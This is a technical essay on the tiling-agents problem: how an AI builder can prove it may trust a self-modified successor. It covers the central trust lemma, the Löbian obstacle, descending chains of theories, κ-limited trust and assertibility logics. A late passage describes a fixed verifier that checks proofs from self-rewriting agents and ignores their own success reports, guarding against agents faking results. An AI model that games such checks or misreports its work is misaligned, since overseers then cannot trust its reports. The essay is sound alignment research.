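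*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives a reason to prefer proofs to tests when a mistake could be catastrophic. If each change that passes its tests still has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 5,000 changes safely is below 1 percent. With proofs from the same axioms, the main risk is that the axioms are false, and that risk doesn't grow with each change. If the axioms are true, every change is as safe as its proof shows.

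### A builder that knows less than the agent it builds

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, an agent called A1 decides whether to build another agent, A0. A0 takes an action only after proving that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing important. If A1 can show that whatever A0 proves is true, A1 can trust A0's actions without predicting them.

A1 and A0 can be the same machine at different times. A reader of the announcement commented that any agent that takes in information about the world constantly modifies itself. An agent deciding today whether to rely on the beliefs it will have next week is in much the same position as A1.

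If A0 has no sensors, all its beliefs are theorems of one theory, T, and A1 knows what T is. "A0 believes φ" then means the same as "T proves φ". A1 therefore only has to show that T's theorems are true. Because of Löb's theorem, it needs a stronger theory than T to do this.

Now suppose that A1 is a design program in a workshop, and A0 is the cold-store robot, which will have a sensor on the front door. At step 5 the sensor will report that the door is open or that it is shut. Neither report is a theorem of T, and A1 doesn't know which one the robot will receive. The robot will then believe things that follow from T and its sensor reports but not from T alone, so a proof that T's theorems are true doesn't cover everything the robot will believe.

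Yudkowsky and Herreshoff first consider a repair that keeps the sensor reports out of A0's beliefs. Before taking an action b when its sensors are in state s, A0 has to prove:

(the sensors are in state s, and A0 does b) → the goal is achieved, or nothing important happens

A0 can prove this conditional from T alone, because it is about what would follow if the sensors were in state s. A1 is then again reasoning about theorems of T. But A1 must show that A0 will follow the rule in every combination of sensor states, and each additional two-state sensor doubles the number of combinations. Ten door switches have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion.

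The repair also makes A0 reason awkwardly. A robot that sees an open door would normally store "the front door is open at step 5" and use it as a premise from then on. Under this rule, it would have to attach the relevant sensor readings to each conclusion as conditions. If it remembered ten switches for a hundred steps, the conditions would have 2 to the power of 1,000 possible records to distinguish.

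### The environment as a set

A person would trust the robot for a simpler reason: its sensors add only truths, and whatever it infers from truths is true. A1 can't use this reason until it can talk about truth in general, because it doesn't know which sentences A0 will come to believe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore have A1 reason in ZF, the standard theory of sets, and treat the whole environment as a set, which they call τ (tau) for "territory".

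For the cold store, τ would contain the doors, the room, the robot and the time steps, and a set for each predicate. The set for "is open at" contains the pair (front door, 5) if the front door is open at step 5. τ also contains the robot's memory, so whether A0 believes something is a fact in τ, just like whether a door is open.

Many sets satisfy A1's axioms about τ, and as far as A1 can tell, any of these sets could be the real environment. The front door is open at step 5 in some of them and shut in others.

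ZF can define "true in τ" using Tarski's clauses, without adding a primitive word for truth. This doesn't conflict with Tarski's undefinability theorem, which concerns a theory's truth predicate for all the sentences of its own language. The definition covers only sentences about τ, which is just one of the sets ZF describes.

The size of τ also removes the gap that Mostowski's construction left. That construction had to use classes to separate true formulas from untrue ones, and the theory's induction axioms did not cover this use of classes. When the formulas are about a single set, the true ones can be separated from the untrue ones using a set. ZF proves by ordinary induction that such a set exists for every level of formula complexity.

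ZF also proves the soundness theorem in a very general form:

If all the sentences in any collection Γ are true in any structure M that is a set, then every sentence logically derivable from Γ is also true in M.

A1 can apply this theorem to τ without knowing exactly what τ is like. It can also let Γ be whatever the robot believes at some later step, including sensor reports that nobody has seen yet. Proofs about T alone could not cover these later beliefs, because T was a fixed list of axioms.

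### The central trust lemma

A1 wants to prove what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *central trust lemma*: if A1 builds A0, then for every sentence about the environment, if A0 believes it, it is true. In slightly simplified notation, A1 should be able to conclude:

@A0 → for every [φ], (τ ⊨ [A0 ⊩ "φ"]) → (τ ⊨ [φ])

Here @A0 means that A1 builds A0, τ ⊨ [φ] means that φ is true in τ, and ⊩ means "believes". Square brackets mark a sentence that A1 is talking about, and quotation marks inside them mark A0's version of that sentence.

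A0 may not use the same words as A1. Suppose the robot records the state of the front door in a compact code, so that "F5+" in its memory means that the front door is open at step 5. A1 then has to keep track of four things:

| | In the cold store |
|---|---|
| A fact in τ | The front door is open at step 5 |
| A1's sentence about that fact, [φ] | "The front door is open at step 5" |
| A0's version of the sentence, "φ" | "F5+" |
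| A1's sentence about A0's belief, [A0 ⊩ "φ"] | "The robot's memory contains 'F5+'" |

Programmers working on a payroll system keep track of the same things. They know that record 4471 stands for a particular employee, so they can ask whether the system marks the record as paid only when that employee has been paid. A programmer who didn't know what the record stood for could check that the system's records agreed with each other, but not that they were correct.

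The lemma does the same for all of A0's sentences. The left-hand side is about the contents of a memory chip, and the right-hand side is about a door. These are separate facts in τ, and for an arbitrary robot one could hold without the other. The announcement recommended reading about correspondence theories of truth before this part of the paper. Those theories hold that a belief is true if the world is as the belief describes it. The mapping from "F5+" to the door makes that idea precise enough for A1 to use in a proof.

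The lemma lets A1 trust A0's actions. Suppose A0 believes "if I start the fan at step 8, the goal will be achieved or nothing important will happen." That sentence is about the environment, so by the lemma it is true. A1 doesn't need to know why A0 believes it or which sensor reports A0 used.

### The induction

A1 proves the lemma by induction on time steps. The property to prove is that every sentence in A0's pool at step u is true in τ under A1's mapping from A0's symbols to the environment.

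- Base case: A0's starting axioms are true in τ. A1 has to believe each of them itself, or prove it from other things it believes about τ.
- Inference: suppose every sentence in the pool at step u is true in τ, and A0 derives a new sentence from them. By the soundness theorem, with the pool as Γ and τ as M, the new sentence is true in τ.
- Sensing: A1 knows from A0's design that A0 accepts a sensor report only when the sensor is in the corresponding state. In symbols, (τ ⊨ [A0 ⊩ "s"]) → (τ ⊨ [S]), where "s" is A0's symbol for the report and S is the state of the environment that it stands for. A new report is therefore true in τ.
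- Sentences already in the pool: each one was true in τ at step u. The expression "true in τ" doesn't mention a step, so the sentence is still true in τ at step u+1.

It follows that every sentence in the pool at any step is true in τ, which is what the lemma asserts.

The proof has to account for what A1 doesn't know. For example, suppose the store's light works like a refrigerator's, and one of the robot's starting axioms is "for every step t, the light is on at t if and only if the front door is open at t." A1 doesn't know whether the door will be open at step 5, so it has to allow for environments where the door is open then and environments where it is closed.

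| The front door at step 5 | Report in the pool at step 6 | Conclusion in the pool at step 7 | The light at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "The front door is open at step 5" | "The light is on at step 5" | On |
| Shut | "The front door is not open at step 5" | "The light is not on at step 5" | Off |

The robot's beliefs in the first environment contradict its beliefs in the second, but each belief is true in the environment where the robot forms it. A1's proof covers both rows without treating them separately, because it depends on the sensor's report being true, regardless of its content.

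If the bulb burns out, the robot's axiom about the light is false, and so is the conclusion it draws when the door is open. A1's proof covers only environments with a working bulb.

### Adding sensors

Suppose A1 decides to give the robot a thermometer as well. The base case stays the same. So does the inference case, since the soundness theorem already allows Γ to contain any true sentences. The sensing case needs one more claim, that the thermometer reports only true temperatures. A robot with 30 door switches needs 30 such claims, or a single claim if the switches have the same design, whereas the earlier repair had to deal with more than a billion combinations of readings.

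A harder case is a sensor that A0 adds for itself after A1 has finished the proof. A1 could have required A0 to install only sound sensors, but then A0 would have to judge which sensors are sound. The induction can still cover this case if the robot separates the signal from its interpretation. Say that A1 has already certified an input port, which reports only whether there is a voltage on line 9. The robot connects a thermostat to that line and derives the following belief:

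"For every step t from 20 onwards, if there is a voltage on line 9 at t, the room is above 4 degrees at t."

If the robot derived this belief from its existing ones by sound rules, the belief is true by the induction hypothesis. The port's report about the voltage is true by the sensing case. "The room is above 4 degrees at step 30" then follows from true premises by ordinary inference, so the proof doesn't need a new case. Schmidhuber's state2theorem has the same design, since it reports only the contents of memory and the axioms supply the interpretation.

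The belief about the thermostat is hard to derive. The robot can compare the thermostat with another thermometer any number of times, but those readings do not imply a claim about every later step. A data sheet does not imply it either, unless the robot has an axiom that the manufacturer's data sheets are correct. A0 can therefore add new sensors without invalidating A1's proof only if its starting axioms already contain enough information about how such sensors work.

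### What the proof relies on

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state some of the proof's assumptions in their construction. The induction implies others, which can be found by asking what would make each case fail. The last column of the table shows which kind each assumption is.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is one fixed set, τ | Everywhere | Stated |
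| No true sentence in the pool expires | Sentences already in the pool | Implied |
| A0's symbols correspond to things in τ | Everywhere | Stated |
| Each symbol keeps the same meaning | Everywhere | Implied |
| The starting axioms are true in τ | Base case | Stated |
| The sensors report only what is so | Sensing | Stated |
| Beliefs enter only by inference and sensing | The list of cases | Implied |
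| Nothing corrupts A0's memory or rules | Inference and sentences already in the pool | Implied |
| A1's theory is true | The conclusion | Implied |
| A1's theory is stronger than A0's | The definition of truth and the soundness theorem | Stated |

τ can stay fixed while doors open and shut only if it contains the whole history of the environment. So either A0 has to store dated sentences, or A1 has to read a date into each sentence that lacks one. If A1 reads "the door is open" as a claim about the step at which A0 stored it, the belief stays true, but A0 will make mistakes if it later uses the sentence as a claim about the present.

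With a complete history, the designer also needs no separate rule against reports that become false when the robot stores them. One example is the report to the vault robot about what its pool would not contain at step 7. In the actual history the pool does contain that sentence, so the report is false in τ, and a sensor that adds it is unsound. But the designer has to show that the sensor will never produce such a report, which may be no easier than applying a separate rule.

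Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say this part of their work covers environments that are deterministic but partly unknown. The induction doesn't need determinism. If someone tosses a coin at step 5 and it lands heads, then "the coin lands heads at step 5" is true in τ, whether or not earlier events determined the result. Determinism matters more when A0 tries to prove what its actions will lead to.

A sensor is sound only relative to a mapping. If an electrician connects the back door's switch to the input that A1 thinks belongs to the front door, "F5+" will appear in memory when the back door is open. A1 reads "F5+" as a sentence about the front door, so the sensor is unsound under A1's mapping. A1 could correct the mapping if it learned of the mistake before the robot started work, and the same sensor would then be sound.

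No such correction is available if the electrician swaps the cables at step 40, while the robot is running. "F" then follows the front door up to step 40 and the back door afterwards. A1 could make all the sensor reports true by adopting a mapping that changes at step 40. But suppose the robot has the axiom "if F is open at t and nobody touches F between t and t+1, F is open at t+1." If the front door is open at step 40 and the back door is shut at step 41, this axiom can be false under the new mapping even though nobody touched either door, so the change that repairs the sensing case breaks the base case.

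The proof covers only beliefs that come from inference or sensing, so it excludes beliefs added by a software update and the assumption that a door is still shut because it was shut an hour ago. Testimony is easier to handle, because the robot can treat it as an ordinary sensor report. If a driver tells the robot that the delivery will come at step 90, the robot can record "the driver said at step 60 that the delivery will come at step 90", which is true if the microphone and the speech recogniser work correctly. To conclude that the delivery will come at step 90, the robot needs a further premise about how reliable the driver is.

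A1 also has to prove that there are no other routes. For the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber could list six instructions and say that there were no more. A1 would have to establish something similar from A0's program, and then from the circuits that run it.

A complete list of instructions describes what the program does only when the hardware works. If one bit of the robot's memory flips, "F5+" may become the code for "the front door is not open at step 5". The pool then contains a false sentence that the robot neither inferred nor sensed. Such a fault can also turn a sound rule into an unsound one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observes that memory corruption is a risk for any agent embedded in the physical world, and that an agent assumes its memory is reliable even when it only looks for correlations between its actions and its observations.

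Because τ includes the robot's memory, A1 can at least state the assumption within its own theory, as an axiom that the memory changes only when the program changes it. Like the axiom about the light, this axiom is a claim about physical objects, so A1 can't derive it from logic or set theory, and a builder can be wrong about it.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, include this kind of failure in their model. They build on work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treat an agent as a part of its environment that other parts can modify. In their model, an agent chooses an action that will leave a successor in its place, and the expected value of the action is:

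P(\*) × V(\*) + the sum, over every possible observation o, of P(o) × V(o, what the successor does after o)

P(o) is the probability that the successor's next observation is o, and V gives the expected value of what follows. P(\*) is the probability that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, so that a cycle of observing and then acting no longer describes what happens. V(\*) is the expected value in that case. A proof that the successor reasons well can raise the agent's estimate of the sum but doesn't affect the first term. The agent has to estimate P(\*) and V(\*) from its knowledge of the physical world.

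**The builder's theory.** The central trust lemma is a theorem of A1's theory, so if some of A1's axioms are false, the lemma may be false even if A1 made no mistake in proving it. Fallenstein and Soares make the same condition explicit for a simpler agent, which has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it has a proof, in a theory T, that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. They conclude that the agent will do at least as well as the default as long as T's theorems are true. If T had a false axiom, the untrusted component could supply a valid proof that a disastrous action is better than the default.

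A1's proof guards against mistakes in the robot's design that A1 could detect from its beliefs, such as a rule that infers too much or a sensor that A1's plans show wired to the wrong door. It can't reveal a false belief about the environment that A1 passed on to the robot.

A1's theory has to be stronger than A0's, in the cold store or any other setting, because a proof that all of A0's beliefs are true in τ also proves that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, A1 can't prove that its own theory is consistent. A1 can therefore use ZF to verify the beliefs of a robot that reasons about doors and temperatures in a weaker theory, but it can't do the same for another builder that also reasons in ZF.

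## From 2012: making the argument for a successor as strong as oneself

The need for a stronger theory becomes a problem when a builder wants a successor as capable as itself, for example when it plans to upgrade its own program and keep working.

Suppose that every agent acts only after proving that its action will achieve a goal G. The builder reasons in a theory T, and so would the successor. To approve the successor in advance, the builder has to prove the following for every action b that the successor might take:

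□(b → G) → (b → G)

In words, if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve it. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b achieves the goal. So the builder would need its own proof that each possible action works, which is the job it wanted to leave to the successor. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the builder and the builder has read every line of the successor's program.

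### Running out of theories

The obvious workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let P₀ be Peano arithmetic, and form each later theory, P₁, P₂ and so on, by adding to the previous theory its soundness schema. An agent that reasons in P₃ can approve a successor that reasons in P₂, which can approve one that reasons in P₁, which can approve one that reasons in P₀. The agent that reasons in P₀ can't approve any successor that uses Peano arithmetic, so the chain ends after three replacements.

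Starting from a theory that contains every Pₙ only delays the end of the chain of successors. That theory proves each Pₙ sound, but the first successor has to use a particular one, perhaps P₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and from there the chain is finite. Longer sequences of theories, numbered by infinite ordinals, also end because ordinals can't decrease forever, which is the same reason Goodstein sequences end.

A designer could choose a starting number too large for any real machine to use up. That might be good enough in practice, but no agent in the chain could approve a replacement that kept its present theory, even if the only change was a better cooling fan.

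A loop of theories doesn't work either. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, explain that if each theory in a loop proved the next one consistent, the first could combine these proofs to prove its own consistency. An infinite chain that never returns to its start is harder to rule out.

### Herreshoff's infinite descent

In "Tiling Agents", Herreshoff constructed an endless chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which proves the next sound. The simplest definition would make Tₙ consist of Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Each theory is then defined by the next, with no last one to start from, so the definition looks circular. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon reports a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

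The simplest definition makes every theory in the chain inconsistent, so Herreshoff attached a condition. Imagine a list of all possible proofs in ZF, one to a line, and call a line *bad* if it is a proof of 0=1. If ZF is consistent, there are no bad lines. In a version close to the one that Łełyk and Walsh use, Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for each sentence A, the axiom:

if there is no bad line up to line n, then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A)

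Tₙ can prove, one line at a time, that no line up to n is bad, and this gives it the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But it can't use Peano arithmetic to prove the general statement that no line is bad, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

The proof that these theories are consistent supposes, for the sake of argument, that a bad line exists.

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then there is a first bad line, number k.
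2. The condition in Tₖ is false, so its extra axioms have no effect and Tₖ proves only what Peano arithmetic proves.
3. The condition in Tₖ₋₁ is true, so Tₖ₋₁ is Peano arithmetic with its own soundness added. Tₖ₋₂ adds the soundness of that theory, and so on up to T₀, which is Peano arithmetic with k rounds of soundness axioms.
4. ZF proves that every theory of this kind is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent".
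5. Now step outside ZF, and suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. ZF could confirm this by checking the proof of 0=1 in T₀. By step 4, ZF would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of each later theory then follows from that of the one before it. For example, if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove that T₁ proves 0=1, and since T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, T₀ would also prove 0=1.

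### Consistent and wrong

Unfortunately, every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let B be the sentence "there is a bad line", and let D be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ proves B". Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves D. Each Tₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves B. It can then reason by cases:

- If there is a bad line, B is true.
- If there is no bad line, the condition in Tₙ's axioms holds, so whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Tₙ₊₁ proves B, so B is true.

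Either way, Tₙ proves B. This holds for every n, so D is true. The argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if D is provable, then D" and, by Löb's theorem, D. Since Peano arithmetic proves only truths, every Tₙ proves B, which is false if ZF is consistent.

An agent that reasons in one of these theories believes that a bad line exists somewhere, but it can check lines forever without finding one. Its beliefs never contradict each other, because it never proves the general statement that every line is good. Herreshoff needed the condition because, without it, the same argument works with 0=1 in place of B, and every theory in the chain proves 0=1.

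The reasoning that gives a cold-store robot a false belief about ZF also produces false beliefs about the store. Suppose the store has a defrost button, and the goal is for some robot to press it eventually. A new robot takes over each day and presses the button unless it can prove that the goal will be achieved anyway. Today's robot knows that tomorrow's will either press the button or prove that a later robot will. Since today's robot trusts tomorrow's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, and leaves it alone. Every later robot reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button, though each believes that a later one will.

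### How much an endless chain can prove

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a fix that Fallenstein made with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. Each theory now asserts, under a similar condition, only that the next one is consistent. A version of the first-bad-line argument shows that all the theories are consistent. This time they are also sound, because the only axiom each adds to Peano arithmetic is that the next theory is consistent, which is true.

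A builder can trust some of its successor's beliefs if it knows only that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the successor proves "the store is intact at every step", and a computer could check any single step. If the store failed at step 900, the successor's theory could also prove that failure by calculation, so the theory would be inconsistent. The builder knows the theory is consistent, so it can conclude that the store never fails. But consistency doesn't support a claim like "someone will press the button eventually", because no finite check can refute it. Fallenstein's chain can therefore handle a goal such as "do not destroy the world", if the world is computable, but not every goal that requires something to happen.

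The theories still get weaker along the chain, since each proves the next one consistent and the next one can't prove its own consistency. But logicians measure the strength of such theories with ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by that measure.

Łełyk and Walsh give an earlier theorem, by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh, that limits all constructions of this kind. A theory is *2-consistent* if it never contradicts a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer could check the rest for any given x and y. The theorem is that no computer program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. A theory is fully sound if all its arithmetical theorems are true, and every fully sound theory is 2-consistent. Now suppose a program lists an endless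 chain in which each theory proves the next one fully sound. If any theory in the chain were fully sound, all the later ones would be too, and the chain from that theory onward would violate the theorem. Every theory in the chain must therefore prove something false, so Herreshoff's false theorem was unavoidable in a chain of that kind.

The restriction to chains that a program can list is important because Łełyk and Walsh construct endless chains of 2-consistent theories that can be defined but that no program can list. Those chains are of little use to a builder that has to write down its successor's axioms.

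If each theory only has to prove the next one consistent, a program can list a chain of sound theories, as in Fallenstein's repair. But Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement that every theory in such a chain proves the next one consistent. If it could, the theories would be inconsistent. So each builder can approve its successor, but can't use Peano arithmetic to show that every later builder will do the same.

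### Trust for κ more steps

In 2012, Benja Fallenstein had proposed another approach, which "Tiling Agents" calls *parametric polymorphism*. All the agents in the chain use the same theory, and each trusts its successor for a limited but unspecified number of steps. The theory is Peano arithmetic with a new symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number. Call it K. For each sentence A(κ), it has the axiom:

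if κ > 0, then (if K proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1))

So when a successor proves something about κ, the builder may believe the same thing about κ − 1.

Suppose again that a new robot takes over the cold store each day. Today's robot wants to prove that the store will stay cold for κ days, counting today. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, today's robot shows directly that the store will stay cold today. It also knows that tomorrow's robot will choose an action only after proving in K that the store will then stay cold for κ days, counting from tomorrow. By the axiom, today's robot may conclude that the store will stay cold for κ − 1 days from tomorrow, which makes κ days including today. If it can also show that tomorrow's robot will find an action that meets this condition, it can approve that robot even though both reason in K.

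A designer can prove by induction that K's axioms are true whatever number κ stands for.

- Base case: let κ be 0. The condition "κ > 0" is false, so every new axiom is true.
- Induction step: suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Logic preserves truth, so every theorem of K is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If K proves A(κ), then A(n) is true, and A(n) is the same as A(κ − 1). So the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1.
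- Conclusion: the axioms of K, and therefore its theorems, are true for every value of κ.

If K proves that the store stays cold for κ days, the designer can conclude that it stays cold forever, because this is true whether κ is 10, 10,000 or any other number. The robot can't draw that conclusion. If it could always infer "A(n) is true for every n" from "K proves A(κ)", then for sentences A that don't mention κ it would have the soundness schema for K, and by Löb's theorem K would prove everything.

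The robot can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because K's theorems are all true when κ is 0. It can prove "if κ > 0, K is consistent", but not that K is consistent. As far as it can tell, its successors' reasoning may break down after κ days. It can still approve them, because its goal covers only κ days.

The limit also affects beliefs that don't mention κ. Suppose the successor proves "if κ > 0, the compressor is safe". The builder has to replace κ with κ − 1, so it learns only that the compressor is safe if κ > 1. If a third robot proves the original statement, the condition becomes κ > 2 by the time it reaches the first robot. The designer therefore has to state the goal in terms of the number of steps.

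The defrost button example shows what the designer gains. Suppose the goal is for a robot to press the button within κ days. If κ is 0, a robot has to press it today. K's theorems are true when κ is 0, so K can't prove that leaving the button until tomorrow achieves the goal, and today's robot therefore presses it. But for the same reason, the robot can't approve a one-day delay even when the delay is sensible.

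### Assertible instead of true

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) keeps the successor's theory as strong as the builder's and changes what the builder has to prove about it. The paper starts with a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A in a system S. In each of the following cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the machine seems to have enough reason to act but can't prove what it needs.

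| Kind of trust | What the machine has proved | What it can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | An assistant that uses S has proved A | A |
| Reflective | S proves A, though the proof is too long to write out | A |
| Reflectively coherent | For every n, S proves A(n) | For every n, A(n) |
| Disjunctive | A is true or S proves A | A |

The naturalistic and reflective cases can be handled by changing the machine's rules slightly, so that whenever A permits an action, "S proves A" permits it too. This doesn't help when the machine knows only that S proves each A(n), or only that one of two things is true. No consistent S that contains Peano arithmetic can always make the inference in the reflectively coherent case. S can prove that, for every n, S proves that n is not the code of a proof of 0=1. If n isn't such a code, S can prove that by calculation. If n is one, S is inconsistent and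 proves everything, including that n isn't one. If S could then infer that no n is such a code, it would have proved its own consistency.

Weaver's solution uses the idea of an *assertible* sentence, one for which there is a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the machine to infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. Weaver calls the reverse inference *release*, and leaves it out because adopting it would mean endorsing all proofs at once, including any that relied on release.

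This keeps the liar paradox from producing a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible by the rule just given, which contradicts L. So L is false. With release, the machine could argue that if L were assertible, L would hold, and since L is false, L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L would be both true and false. Without release, the argument stops at "L is false". Weaver also has to give up the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not, because that assumption would make it possible to prove that a contradiction is assertible.

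The extended system also has a single axiom stating that all its main axioms are assertible. Davey's theory of truth could prove each of its axioms true, but not the single statement that all of them are true, and this extra axiom fills the corresponding gap. The usual induction then works inside the system. Every axiom is assertible, and if A and "if A then B" are assertible, so is B. The system therefore proves, in a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

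This is what Weaver means by saying that such a system "effectively verifies its own soundness". It does not prove that its theorems are true, or that it is consistent, because it can't infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible. The axioms don't ensure that assertible sentences are true either, since they are still satisfied if every sentence counts as assertible, including 0=1. In Weaver's example, S is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The extended system still proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it also proves that 0=1 is assertible.

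The guarantee useful to a designer comes from a separate theorem, which Weaver proves from outside the extended system. If S is sound, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. To rely on this guarantee, the designer still has to believe that S is sound.

To use the system, the machine needs a new rule for acting: whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. All four cases in the table then work. In the disjunctive case, for example, A is assertible if it is true or if the system proves it, so the machine may act either way.

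A successor that acts for itself is harder, because the builder has to approve all its future judgements. Weaver's version requires each agent to prove that its action will make the goal assertible to a certain depth. The builder's depth is κ₁ and its successor's is κ₂. Each depth is one more than the next, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever. The builder can show that whatever its successor proves is assertible, which adds the one layer it needs to get from κ₂ to κ₁. Any finite number of these equations has a solution if κ₁ is large enough, so the equations are consistent. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of them, since the sequence would decrease forever. Weaver thought such an odd solution was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. The alternative is to use the successor only to prove theorems, not to act.

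### Does trust require believing that the logic is sound?

A later objection was that the obstacle depends on a bad definition of trust. An agent that reasons in a logic L can't prove that its conclusions are true of the world, because the rules of L don't determine what the symbols of L refer to. The agent acts on its conclusions anyway, so it must be assuming they are reliable. It could assume the same of a successor's proofs in L. On this view, a definition by which an agent fails to trust itself must be wrong, and Löb's theorem limits only what the agent can prove about its logic, not whether the agent can rely on that logic.

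The main reply was that the obstacle arises when the builder has to decide whether to switch on a successor whose proofs don't exist yet. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from checking a finished proof line by line, whoever wrote it.

The reply also addressed what the builder does with its belief that L is reliable. If it uses the belief as a premise, it reasons in a stronger logic, L plus "L is sound". It can then approve a successor that uses only L, but not one that has the same extra premise. If it neither uses the belief as a premise nor changes how it acts, it still refuses to build the successor.

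The objector then suggested that both agents could hold the extra belief but accept only proofs in L. This lets the builder rely on a successor that only proves things. But if the builder also needs a proof in L before it builds anything, it can't justify building an agent that acts on such proofs, so the obstacle returns. The objector considered whether a successor will act on its reasoning a separate problem, while the person who replied thought delegating the action was the whole purpose. Years later, that person conceded that insisting on one definition of trust had been a mistake.

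Every agent relies on some logic without proving it sound, so the objection is right that no such proof is required. But the objection also needs a rule for when the builder may act on that reliance. Weaver had already shown that such a rule can be written for an assistant that only reports theorems, and that it does not extend easily to a successor that acts.

Another option is to check each conclusion as it arrives. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) does this with agents that rewrite their own code while they search for proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A fixed program that the agents can't change checks each proof against the original statement and rejects commands that could substitute an easier theorem. It also marks an intermediate result as solved only after checking it. The system ignores the agents' own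 reports of success and counts a conclusion only if this program accepts it, so the agents' reasoning doesn't have to be reliable. Because the program is fixed, it never has to approve its own successor, a problem that arises when a proof checker is replaced.

Checking a proof is easier than checking a whole new agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines the limits of systems that change an agent only after verifying that the change is an improvement. It compares these limits with Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs compute. The paper's question, however, concerns a pair, the present agent and the proposed change, and its constructions rely on programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. A builder that insists on proofs may also reject good changes because it can't prove that they are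 improvements.

### Agents that may not know what they believe

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) looks for the problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds for belief if the agent can form self-referential sentences and its beliefs satisfy versions of D1, D2 and D3. The belief version of D3 is *positive introspection*: if the agent believes A, it believes that it believes A.

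The most common logic of belief includes positive introspection and the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. By D1, the agent believes that it does not believe 0=1. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent does believe 0=1, as in the derivation of Gödel's second theorem. This contradicts the second axiom.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection for belief, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. Ahrenbach considers this more realistic for agents with limited evidence, and rejects the assumption that agents believe all their beliefs to be knowledge. In the stronger logic, an agent believes A only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know A; in the weaker one, only if it doesn't know that it fails to know A.

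Leaving out D3 blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem for belief, but it doesn't help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like Peano arithmetic. For that agent, D3 is a mathematical fact about proofs, so a designer can't leave it out.

Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge has a further problem. In both logics, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, S would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know S, and S is true. But this argument proves S within the logic, so the agent knows S, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963, and it does not use positive introspection. The logics are consistent if they exclude such sentences, but Ahrenbach criticises the standard logics for needing the same exclusion.

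## From 2013: beliefs that are probable instead of certain

The builders in the last section acted only on proofs. But no one can prove that a door switch will never jam, and a designer can often say only that each step is very unlikely to add a false belief to the pool. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reached this case late in "Tiling Agents" and left it unsolved. According to the abstract quoted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they had only "a very crude extension" of their methods to probabilities.

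### How small risks add up

The induction still works if the designer keeps track of the risk. Let s be the chance that a starting belief is false, and let e be the greatest chance that any one step adds a false belief to a pool of only true beliefs.

- Base case: at the start, the chance that the pool contains a false belief is s.
- Induction step: the pool contains a false belief after a step only if it already contained one or the step added one to a true pool. The chance that the step did so is at most e, so the total chance rises by at most e.
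- Conclusion: after n steps, the chance that the pool contains a false belief is at most s + n × e.

If the starting beliefs are certainly true, the bound is simply n × e. It holds however the errors are related to each other. If they are independent and each has chance e, the chance of no error at all is (1 − e)ⁿ. For a million steps, this gives:

| Chance of error at each step | Bound on the chance of any error | Chance of no error, if independent |
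|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100% | about 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | about 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | about 99.9% |

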